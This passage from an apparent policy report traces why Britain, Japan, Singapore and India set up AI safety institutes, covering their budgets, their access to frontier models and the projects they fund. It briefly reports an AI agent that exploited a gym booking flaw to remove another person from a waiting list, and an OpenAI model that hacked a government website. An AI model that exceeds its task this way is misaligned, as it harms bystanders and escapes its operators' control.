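The wish to lead is the easiest motive to document, because ministers mentioned it repeatedly. In the launch statement they wrote of cementing Britain's "position as a world leader in AI safety" and of making the country the "home of AI safety". In April they had wanted to lead in AI as a whole. Leading in safety was probably cheaper. A hundred million pounds would not have gone far towards a British rival to ChatGPT, but it paid for a head start in government testing. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report, calls the institute the best-funded government-backed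 AI body in the world. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, also by Bloomberg reporters, describes it as a way for Britain to keep a foothold in AI and to play a political role distinct from that of Brussels, which regulates more heavily.

The science and technology department, which hosts the institute, may also have had an interest in creating it, since the department was only a few months old in April 2023. But this is weak evidence, because the department would have been the natural host anyway.

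Fear of frontier risks and the wish to lead probably explain different parts of the decision. Without the fear, Britain would still have had a taskforce, but one that worked on British models and public-service trials. If ministers had not also wanted to lead, they could have put the testers in a less prominent body, such as the Alan Turing Institute, which they described as the national institute for data science and AI and asked the new body to work closely with. Instead they created a separate institute, called it the world's first, and launched it in front of foreign leaders.

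### What Britain offered other governments

Britain wanted to lead other countries and began recruiting them the day it launched its institute. It made them offers, which could serve as inducements, teach them or simply draw attention to its example. There is no sign that it threatened anyone, and it had little leverage to do so.

The Bletchley summit promoted safety institutes mainly by teaching other governments. An invitation was valuable, but Britain could hardly have made having an institute a condition of attending when nearly all its guests lacked one. More importantly, governments and companies at the summit agreed to collaborate on safety testing, and Sunak's government presented its institute as Britain's contribution. A government that takes part in joint testing needs somebody to do the tests, so the agreement gave other governments a reason to build their own teams. On the same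 day, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo endorsed the underlying principle that "governments should develop capabilities to test the safety of frontier AI systems".

Britain also announced two partnerships at the launch. The American one cannot have persuaded the United States to create an institute, since it already planned to, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised only that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". The partnership probably helped Britain's standing as much as it helped the American institute. The agreement with Singapore looks more like equals learning from each other. Under it, the British institute and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority would build evaluation tools together. It followed agreements on technology and data that the two governments had signed earlier that year.

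The other reactions that Britain published at the launch varied in warmth. Canada and Japan welcomed the institute, and Canada's minister offered the expertise of his country's AI institutes. The German government wrote that it was "interestedly taking notice". Japan, Canada and Singapore announced or designated institutes within seven months, while Germany took until 2026. Four countries are too few to show whether British persuasion worked better on some governments than on others, or whether the governments that sent warmer messages were already planning institutes.

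Britain's most widely used export is Inspect, open-source software that the institute built for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some evaluators in the United States, and that British firms gain from a supply of workers who know the same tools. It is hard to call this coercion, because any user can modify Inspect or stop using it. Inspect also helps mostly after a government has decided to act, by making an institute cheaper to run. Over time it may make the institutes more alike, because people who use the same software tend to ask similar questions about a model. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how a shared profession influences organisations.

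The institute's staff teach other governments directly through visits. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened an AI security centre the next year. The timing is consistent with British influence, but a researcher at an Australian think tank had helped to organise the visit, so at least some Australians were already looking for advice. Money would be a clearer incentive, and it is more likely to matter in Kenya than in countries as rich as Japan or Canada.

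When Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered in November 2026 to share the institute's expertise, he also set out a diplomatic plan. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of the four guardrails he proposes is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He also promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If governments accepted the guardrail on independent checks, they would need evaluators. Some might create institutes to provide them, but others might see less need for one if Britain would do the testing or share its results. Britain's success as a global hub could therefore slow the creation of similar institutes elsewhere.

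### From safety to security

Technology secretary Peter Kyle's department changed the institute's name in February 2025, the same month as the American vice-president's dismissive speech in Paris. American politics may well have affected the timing and the choice of word, but the security work began before the name changed. The taskforce's advisory board already included people from national security in 2023. In November 2024 the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with the institute and the intelligence agency GCHQ among its partners, to keep Britain ahead in what it called "the new AI arms race" (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). The announcement came about three weeks after Donald Trump's election victory, which is usually too little time for officials to assemble a laboratory with so many partners.

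The institute's scope seems to have narrowed as well as its name changing. At the launch in 2023, the government listed bias and misinformation among the risks to explore. By May 2026, The Indian Express described the institute's main concerns as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Improve the News' *UK: AI Safety Institute Becomes AI Security Institute* reports that supporters of the new name argued that security had always been a key focus and that the name described the work better, but the narrower scope suggests this is only partly right.

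The economic argument of April 2023 remained after the institute was renamed. The renamed institute offered researchers a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists the fund's aims as national security, public confidence in AI and wider adoption across the economy.

### The dispute over American models

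The institute's reliance on goodwill became a political problem in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it the new Mythos 5.1 model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

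On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies for an American review first. An American official explained that these were American companies and that the government already had this policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to be complying. It had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

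The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety and calling for a single set of global principles. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied the Americans, and on 11 October The Telegraph reported that they had restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the same as the time between the two newspaper reports. It must have been longer for Mythos 5.1, because de Zoete's letter came before the first report. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and when Narayan announced that testing of the latest models was under way, he did not name them all.

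The institute's access to AI models has since produced results. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) described a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. The first time the institute used the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in just over five hours. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, which suggests that OpenAI was cooperating closely.

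The dispute is good evidence that Britain values access for its own sake, because a minister put political effort into recovering it. It is less useful for distinguishing the desire for access from the desire for standing, because losing the models in the week of the UN speech was both inconvenient and humiliating, and Burnham would have wanted them back for either reason. The dispute also showed that a government's own motives can achieve only so much when it depends on foreign technology. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

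### New money and a lasting motive

Less than two weeks after that speech, the Treasury announced the extra £120 million for the institute. Ministers argued in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the economy would gain from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. They also hoped that better security would give investors confidence and speed up adoption. Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the Budget included the sum.

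Recent events made the case easier to argue. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times. A month earlier, the public had learned that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website. These threats did not depend on what other governments thought of Britain, so the reasons for the new money look largely domestic.

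The motive has also outlasted the people who first held it. Sunak, a Conservative, created the institute. A Labour government renamed it, and Burnham, the second Labour prime minister since Sunak, gave it more money. A new government could easily have closed a predecessor's favourite project or let it shrink, especially after Washington lost interest in the word "safety". The emphasis shifted from British-built AI to frontier risk and then to security, but the hope that safer AI would help the economy was present in both 2023 and 2026.

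The institute now supplies some of the evidence for its own importance. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called itself "highly uncertain". Burnham cited the letter when he warned a parliamentary committee of a dangerous tipping point, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Any body that measures a risk has some interest in the risk being taken seriously. But Burnham also pointed to an attack, apparently AI-assisted, that had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and the evidence that this had happened did not depend on the institute.

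The institute could lose its central place even if concern about AI lasts. In the October package, the Treasury gave £165 million to biosecurity, £60 million to a cyber defence programme and £70 million to a centre for finding vulnerabilities. Together these come to more than twice the institute's £120 million. The Treasury also put more money into British chips and AI companies, partly to reduce reliance on foreign technology, so the "sovereign" aim of April 2023 has returned alongside the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as supporting British firms that check AI systems and researching ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. If Washington withdrew the models for good, Britain would still have reasons to pay for that work, although it would be much less like the work of the 2023 institute.

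## Japan and Singapore: the early followers in Asia

Japan launched its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Singapore gave the same title to an existing university centre on 22 May, during the Seoul summit, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Neither government waited for evidence that the British model worked, so learning from Britain's results can explain very little of their decisions. They may have been imitating Britain or keeping in step with allies. But both had worked on AI governance before Britain had an institute, so they may have given a new name to work they already wanted to do.

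### An institute in six weeks

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) presents Japan's institute as a response to "growing international interests" in AI safety. It names the American and British institutes as partners and mentions no accident, inquiry or request from industry at home. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's deputy director, gave a similar account in an interview, マイナビニュース's *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026), saying that concern about AI safety was growing worldwide and Japan wanted to join the international work early and help lead it. The institute opened about a month and a half after the prime minister announced it, which Hiramoto attributed to work already under way on AI guidelines for business.

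The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under METI and the Digital Agency. Its first tasks were to study safety standards, develop evaluation methods and cooperate with institutes abroad. It advises the government and has no regulatory powers. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) lists ten ministries and agencies as founders, including the police and the defence ministry, along with five technical and research bodies. Having so many founders slowed the institute down, and its staff complained of a "multi-layered" structure in which each body had its own rules for handling information.

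In early 2026 Hiramoto counted about 20 full-time staff at Japan's institute and 10 who also worked elsewhere. Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) list ¥380 million for the institute in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and about ¥20 billion in initial funding for the British one. The two sums cover different periods, but Japanese officials used the comparison to argue that their institute had far too little money. They put the British staff at about 200, including 90 experts. The Indian Express's lower figure of about 100 may count only the experts.

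Much of this fits emulation: the borrowed name, the international reason, the date soon after a summit and the small budget. METI later conceded in its plan to strengthen the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), that staffing and funding had been fragile since the founding, which left the institute unable to do enough on safety and security. A government seriously worried about frontier models in February 2024 would probably have spent more. But a small budget would also suit a government that mainly wanted guidelines and standards, which are cheap to write.

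### What the Hiroshima Process explains

The best evidence for an earlier Japanese motive is the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks on rules for advanced AI that Japan started in 2023 when it chaired the G7. The talks produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, which the G7 leaders published a few days before the Bletchley summit. In the code, the G7 asks companies to test their models, but somebody still had to work out how to test them. Japan had good reason to want a say in those methods because it had led the talks.

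The Hiroshima Process therefore shows that Japan wanted to lead on AI rules before Britain had an institute, but not that it wanted an institute of its own. The Cabinet Office's account of the founding starts with the British summit, after which Britain and the United States created institutes, followed by Japan. Without the British example, Japan would probably have continued with its guidelines and given evaluation work to an existing agency. IPA would have been an obvious choice, since Japan put the institute there anyway.

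The influence of Japan's alliance with the United States is harder to judge. The institute's first publication was a "crosswalk", a document that matches the terms in Japan's business guidelines with those in the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The institute then translated the American framework into Japanese and checked the wording with the US Commerce and State departments. But Japanese officials had begun the crosswalk in January 2024, before the institute opened, and Japan, as a trading country, has commercial reasons to align its rules with those of its main AI supplier. This looks at most like soft coercion, and there is no sign that the US government demanded an institute. Japan seems to have modelled the institute's form on Britain's and taken much of its early content from the United States.

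### Guidance for companies that use AI

Japan's institute has mostly served companies that build or sell AI systems in Japan. In September 2024 it published one guide on what to evaluate and another on how to red-team. About a year later it extended the evaluation guide to systems that handle images and sound as well as text. It also released a free evaluation tool with test data, according to its summary of fiscal 2025 activities, *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. Hiramoto also described a handbook for companies whose AI has caused an incident and a draft guide for chief AI officers, a job that many Japanese companies had created without defining it.

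In its first year, the institute's staff gave about 60 talks in Japan, including to the main business federation, and 14 lectures or training sessions for foreign audiences. This focus on domestic audiences suggests that the institute did not exist mainly to impress other governments.

This work fits the industrial motive well. Hiramoto said that developers want to innovate without worry and that buyers want to know which products they can trust. He added that Japanese vendors would find it easier to sell abroad if countries agreed on how to evaluate AI. The industry ministry is one of two ministries that supervise the institute, and the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

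It is less clear whether Japan needed a safety institute to encourage AI use. In *AISIへの期待*, Cabinet Office official 齊藤 (2026) presented survey results showing that 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 60% in Germany and 81% in China. Among companies, the figure was 55% in Japan and at least 90% in Germany, China and the United States. If people are avoiding AI because they fear unsafe products, guides and tests could help. But they may also see no use for it, and the official was speaking two years after the institute opened. The institute's staff acknowledged in their first annual report that users wanted help using AI as well as making it safe. The institute has since moved towards providing that help, which looks like localisation.

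Japan's interest in the most powerful models became much clearer in 2026. In July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to strengthen the institute so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). She also wanted Japan to host an AI summit soon. Four days later the cabinet approved a revised AI plan. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* connects the revision with Anthropic's Mythos model and the growing danger of cyberattacks. But Mythos can't have started the effort, because Anthropic announced the model in April and METI's plan dates from January. METI had argued then that Britain was building its own evaluation tools and the United States was strengthening its ability to assess high-risk models. Japan may by then have been learning from the other institutes or competing with them, and the Cabinet Office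 wanted a stronger institute partly so that Japan could lead international rule-making.

### Singapore's centre before and after its new title

Singapore had a funded research centre before any country had an AI safety institute it could copy. Josephine Teo, the minister for communications, launched the Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. It researched "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing private information and tools to check whether AI performs as promised. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's announcement of the launch, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), also promoted AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to test their AI systems and show others the results. Ten companies had helped test the first version.

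The official purpose of the 2024 designation was to address gaps in the global science of AI safety, using Singapore's existing work on testing. The table compares the 2022 announcement with two later descriptions, IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* and Singapore AISI's *About Us*.

| | Digital Trust Centre in 2022 | The same centre as an AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Nanyang Technological University | The same university; IMDA sets baseline policy and represents the institute abroad |
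| Money | S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation | The same S$50 million grant, which began in October 2022 |
| Original tasks | Research, market-ready products, a place for companies to try out data-sharing tools, and 100 trained researchers | The same four |
| AI work | Trustworthy AI, as one theme beside privacy | Testing of models, safe design, checks on AI-generated content, and advice on governance |
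| Foreign partners | A Montreal centre, for privacy technology | Other institutes, including those of Japan, Canada and South Korea |

The original tasks and the grant stayed the same, while the AI work and the foreign partnerships grew. The institute's own account gives no staff number, so its size is hard to compare with Japan's. In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for AI research over five years, with responsible AI among the topics, according to CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026). That may eventually pay for some of the institute's work, but it is a general research budget, not a measure of spending on the institute.

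### What relabelling can and cannot show

Singapore shows that a government's interest can come before its institute. The centre opened 17 months before the Bletchley summit, so Britain cannot have inspired it. Since 2022, one of its aims has been to make Singapore a trusted hub for digital business. The staff, host and funding were already in place, so designating the centre as the AI safety institute required few new resources. The designation is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the government felt about frontier risks.

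The comparison does not show that only the name changed. If the centre had spent a tenth of its grant on AI testing in 2023 and more than half in 2025, its work would have changed greatly, but the total would still be S$50 million. Only spending by project or a list of researchers by field would reveal such a shift. The comparison also can't show that the new title caused the new tasks. ChatGPT appeared between the two dates, and a centre for trustworthy AI would very likely have begun testing language models anyway.

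Singapore had only some elements of a safety institute in 2022. The centre worked mostly on privacy and data sharing, while IMDA and the data protection commission had developed the AI Verify testing framework. The centre's new title brought the testing work closer to its researchers and gave foreign institutes an obvious partner.

But Singapore could cooperate with Britain without the title of AI safety institute. IMDA had agreed in November 2023 to build evaluation tools with the British institute. When the two countries signed a broader AI safety agreement a year later, the centre was named as Singapore's institute, but the agreement still covered IMDA's own safety work, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. Singapore more likely wanted the title for recognition and a place in the planned International Network. Kenya later joined the network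 without a clearly established institute, but Singapore's officials could not have known in May 2024 that this would be possible. Singapore's interest in trustworthy AI was therefore its own, but outside influence probably determined the institute's name and when it was designated.

### Testing in Asian languages

Singapore's institute most clearly meets a local need by testing AI in languages other than English. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and developers may not notice. Singapore has four official languages, including Malay and Tamil, and its people use AI heavily. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singaporeans use Anthropic's Claude at nearly six times the rate expected for the country's population.

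Singapore's institute does some of this testing with other institutes. It has worked with Japan to translate safety tests into other languages, and with Canada to examine whether an AI model that grades other models' answers does so consistently across languages. It has also worked with South Korea to test whether AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf, leak data during routine tasks. Japan and Singapore jointly chaired the session on multilingual evaluation at the International Network's first meeting. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants.

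This work also serves Singapore's wish for influence. The institute runs workshops and red-teaming contests for partners in Southeast Asia, and a reputation for testing in local languages could lead them to turn to Singapore first for help. The two motives are hard to separate because the same tests serve both, but a purely symbolic institute would have little reason to run them. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, credits Singapore with having red-teamed a frontier model while many other institutes were still setting up.

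Singapore also uses the institute's research to help companies. In October 2026 IMDA drew on it for a guide to testing AI agents. The guide tells companies to identify the risks, design tests, study the results and logs, and keep monitoring the agent afterwards. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list, which is one reason to look at everything an agent does rather than only its final result. On the day the guide was published, the AI Verify Foundation accredited five private companies to test AI for others. IMDA's chief executive said the aim was to help organisations adopt AI with more confidence, which is close to what Teo had wanted from AI Verify in 2022.

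### Late agreements with developers

Access to unreleased models was probably not either government's original motive for creating an institute. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, 20 months after opening, agreeing to share information on evaluation and develop tests together, according to a summary by the Cabinet Office (内閣府). Takaichi also asked at the time for more investment in Japan. Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft on testing frontier models in June 2026, amid concern about Mythos (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*).

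Singapore's agreement with Anthropic followed in October. It provides for technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models, but an Anthropic executive said that Singapore would not get priority access to unreleased ones. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, which gives the government a reason to want the company's models to sell well as well as to be safe.

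## India: a public argument over whether to follow the model

The Indian government announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, after think tanks, charities, companies and officials had spent eight months discussing whether the country needed one and what it should do. Much of that discussion was published, so it is unusually easy to find the reasons people gave before there was a decision to defend. There is much less evidence of results. In October 2026, a senior official still said the institute was yet to be formally created.

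### From the cabinet to Seoul

India planned to fund AI safety work before it considered an institute. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.25 billion). Most of the money was for computing power, Indian-made models, start-ups and training, but the announcement on the prime minister's website, *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*, also promised indigenous tools for "safe, trusted and ethical AI". This became Safe and Trusted AI, one of the mission's seven pillars. The cabinet acted four months after India signed the Bletchley declaration, so the first summit may have had some influence on the pillar. But the pillar, with its checklists, guidelines and research projects, did not resemble the British institute.

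At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). This was the looser of the two groups that formed there. India was not part of the other group, ten countries and the EU, which issued the leaders' declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) and signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), the founding document of the International Network.

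Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, nevertheless saw India's participation in the ministerial statement as a sign of political appetite for an institute. They wrote in late June for Carnegie India, the Indian centre of an American think tank, and called the spread of institutes since the first summit the "Bletchley effect".

Some of Mohanty and Bharadwaj's arguments for an institute were domestic. It would give expert backing to safety tools that India was already developing. Companies would probably support it, because the ability to test AI might reduce the need for burdensome regulation and compatible tests would help them in foreign markets. The two also argued that an institute would keep India in the international talks, including the next summit in France. A university or a standards office could have met most of the domestic aims, so the argument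 about the talks most clearly supports a British-style institute.

### Why follow any model?

By September the same think tank was publishing doubts. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024), then Carnegie India's director, drew on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society and found two camps.

The supporters thought an institute on India's own terms could encourage other developing countries to follow, so that rich states would not write the global norms alone. It could also give the government testing skills it lacked. But they did not fully share the British view of the problem. India had recently chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an alliance of 29 countries, and people involved in its negotiations told Chaudhuri that access to computing power mattered at least as much as the risks Britain and the United States focused on.

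The sceptics, who included companies and policymakers, feared having to deal with one more office when several ministries already had their own views on AI regulation. Some also asked whether India was considering an institute only because "the West" wanted it to. This is the coercion explanation, and little evidence supports it. There is no sign that a threat, a condition or foreign money lay behind India's decision, and India had stayed out of the leaders' declaration at Seoul without any obvious penalty.

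Chaudhuri asked why India needed to follow any model or combination of models. He pointed to the country's "techno-legal" approach to its public digital systems, in which engineers write protections such as privacy into the software instead of leaving them to a regulator. He thought India could do something similar for AI and need not call the result an institute. He imagined a centre at a leading technology university or a start-up hub, with cheap computing power and open-source models that people could adapt with data from India and similar countries. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there alongside Germans and Americans.

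He meant this centre to meet the safety needs in the Bletchley declaration, but he described its laboratories in far more detail than any testing. The centre would have addressed the supporters' complaint about computing power, but it is less clear how it would have found out whether a model was dangerous.

### The ministry consults

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) held a closed consultation on 7 October 2024. Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, citing the Hindustan Times, reports that the ministry sought views from companies including Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, and from industry associations, several Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), policy consultancies and civil society groups. Officials told them the institute would set standards and guidelines but would not act as a regulator.

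The ministry sent its questions in advance, asking about the institute's aims, structure and partners, how the institute could develop tools suited to "India's unique challenges", and what part it should play in global discussions. The ministry did not ask whether India should have an institute. Chaudhuri had found little clarity on that only three weeks earlier, so officials either decided very quickly or, more likely, were already leaning towards one.

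The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a Delhi charity that works with marginalised communities, sent its answers three days before the meeting. In its *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), the foundation worried less about security than about bad decisions by systems whose training had left things out. It wanted the institute to develop ways for users to complain about bias, malfunctions and invasions of privacy, and to look at the environmental cost of AI and the unethical collection of data. It also asked for civil society groups to get at least 20% of the places and for the communities most likely to suffer harm to be represented.

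The foundation's proposal was about as far from a British-style testing team as any in the debate. Yet the foundation also recommended formal agreements with the British and American institutes and wanted India to become a "global standard maker". In India, the same people often made both the local and the international arguments.

Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, combined them too. She worked at The Dialogue, a Delhi think tank that the ministry had consulted, and proposed safety checks for particular uses of AI in health care, finance and logistics. She also stressed that India could have the first AI safety institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between developed and developing countries. This appeal to standing fits competition as well as emulation, because only one country can be first.

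The most direct evidence of imitation comes from S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant. At a Microsoft event in Bangalore around November 2024, he said that AI safety institutes seemed to be "the flavour of the day across the world", and that India was trying to establish one to understand the subject better (Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*). The comment was offhand, but officials have little reason to admit that they are following a fashion. According to the same report, he thought existing laws had worked reasonably well against deepfakes in that year's elections. If so, a failure at home is unlikely to have forced the ministry to act.

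### UNESCO's part

In mid-November the ministry held a separate consultation with UNESCO, the UN agency that Finnemore found had taught governments to create science councils. In India, UNESCO was instead promoting its recommendation on AI ethics. According to Asia Insurance Post's *UNESCO, IT Ministry host multi-stakeholder consultation on safety, ethics in AI* (2024), the consultation aimed to produce a report on AI policy that would help India put the recommendation into practice. Businessworld describes the exercise as part of a "readiness assessment", a tool for finding out how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically.

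The ministry had held its meeting on the institute five weeks earlier, so UNESCO cannot have given it the idea. UNESCO may have strengthened the emphasis on fairness and inclusion, but the mission had been promising tools for ethical AI since March. UNESCO seems to have provided general encouragement, and the British institute and the summits are still much more likely to be the source of the model.

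Officials continued to reassure companies that they did not want heavy regulation. In December Krishnan said that starting with regulation would hurt innovation and that the ministry would work on assessing AI instead (Inc42's *Working On A Mechanism To Evaluate Safety Of AI*). Later that month a member of parliament, Derek O'Brien, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, described the whole IndiaAI Mission at length but did not answer the question. His reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), confirms only that the ministry had consulted on the institute's framework, scope and way of working.

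### Who set the date?

The IndiaAI Safety Institute was a small part of the event at which Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced it. Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the official release, is largely about 18,693 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI, and an Indian AI model that Vaishnaw hoped would be ready within six months. It cites the institute as evidence of the government's commitment to safety and promises a "techno-legal approach".

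Ten days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, which showed that a developer outside the United States could come close to the best American systems, apparently at a much lower cost. The press release claims that India had about nine times as many chips as DeepSeek. Business Standard's *India to host DeepSeek on its servers to address privacy concerns* reports that Vaishnaw also promised to host DeepSeek's models in India to address worries about data privacy. Two days later the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the mission's next year, an increase that Informist's *Amid DeepSeek shock, IndiaAI Mission gets INR 20 bln for FY26* (2025) linked to the Chinese model.

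DeepSeek was not the reason India wanted an institute, because the ministry had been consulting about one since October. It may be why Vaishnaw wanted a big announcement that week, but the mission's schedule is nearly as good an explanation. The ministry had invited offers of computing power in August 2024 and opened the financial bids on 22 January, so by the end of the month it had chips to announce. On 6 January it had also opened a public consultation on a report about AI governance guidelines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology opened consultation* (2025).

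The Paris summit is a stronger candidate. It began on 10 February, less than two weeks after the announcement, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it with the French president. A co-chair had an obvious reason to arrive with an institute, and Mohanty and Bharadwaj had already cited the summit in June as a reason to have one. But Vaishnaw did not save the news for Paris, where Brazil announced its own institute. He announced it alongside news about chips, DeepSeek and an Indian chatbot, which was an odd choice if he wanted foreign governments to notice.

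More than a year after Vaishnaw announced the institute, its scope of work was still undecided, so its progress can hardly have determined when he announced it. The arrival of the chips is enough to explain the date, even without the Paris summit. The summit may have added some urgency, but showing that would require a cabinet note or an internal timetable.

Foreign events better explain the earlier step, when the idea of an institute reached India's agenda in 2024. The first essay proposing one appeared five weeks after the Seoul summit and relied on what India had agreed to there. In October the ministry asked for advice on working with institutes abroad, and in November its top official called them a worldwide fashion. The government probably then waited for a convenient day at home to announce its own.

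### A hub and its spokes

The government chose a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central office works with universities, research bodies and companies that carry out projects. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the mission as "incubating" the institute. The design resembles Chaudhuri's idea of a central place connected to existing groups. Sahiba had recommended a hub-and-spoke model by name in October, but the ministry had just consulted her think tank, among others, so she may have been responding to the ministry's own plan.

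The mission had already chosen eight projects when Vaishnaw made his announcement:

| Topic | Who does the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Making a trained model forget particular data |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Artificial data that reduces bias in training sets |
| Bias | National Institute of Technology, Raipur | Fairer AI in health care |
| Explainable AI | A defence institute in Pune and a private company | Security systems whose decisions people can understand |
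| Privacy | IIT Delhi, two other institutes and the state telecoms engineering centre | Models that protect personal data |
| Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi and the telecoms engineering centre | Tools to assess whether a model is fair |
| Auditing | Civic Data Labs | An open-source kit for checking algorithms with public participation |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, and the telecoms engineering centre | Risk and transparency checks for language models |

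A second call for projects in December 2024 covered deepfake detection, watermarking and labelling AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and stress tests. None of the 13 topics in the two calls concerns biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, although the stress tests could in principle include them. No project obviously needs access to unreleased models. The work suits a country that worries mainly about harm to the people who use AI.

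The design gave marginalised communities less than the Digital Empowerment Foundation had hoped. The January announcement lists universities, start-ups, industry and government as partners, but does not mention civil society or reserved places. A 2026 job advertisement does include civil society among the partners.

The Indian institute has no regulatory role, which was the main assurance companies had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* criticised the plan because companies could choose whether to follow the institute's recommendations. Companies have the same choice with the British institute, but its testers can at least show developers specific weaknesses in their models. The Indian institute mainly funds research, so it has less influence over developers.

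### Money, staff and results

The mission's budget shows how little of it is for safety. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* gives the planned spending over five years:

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
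| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

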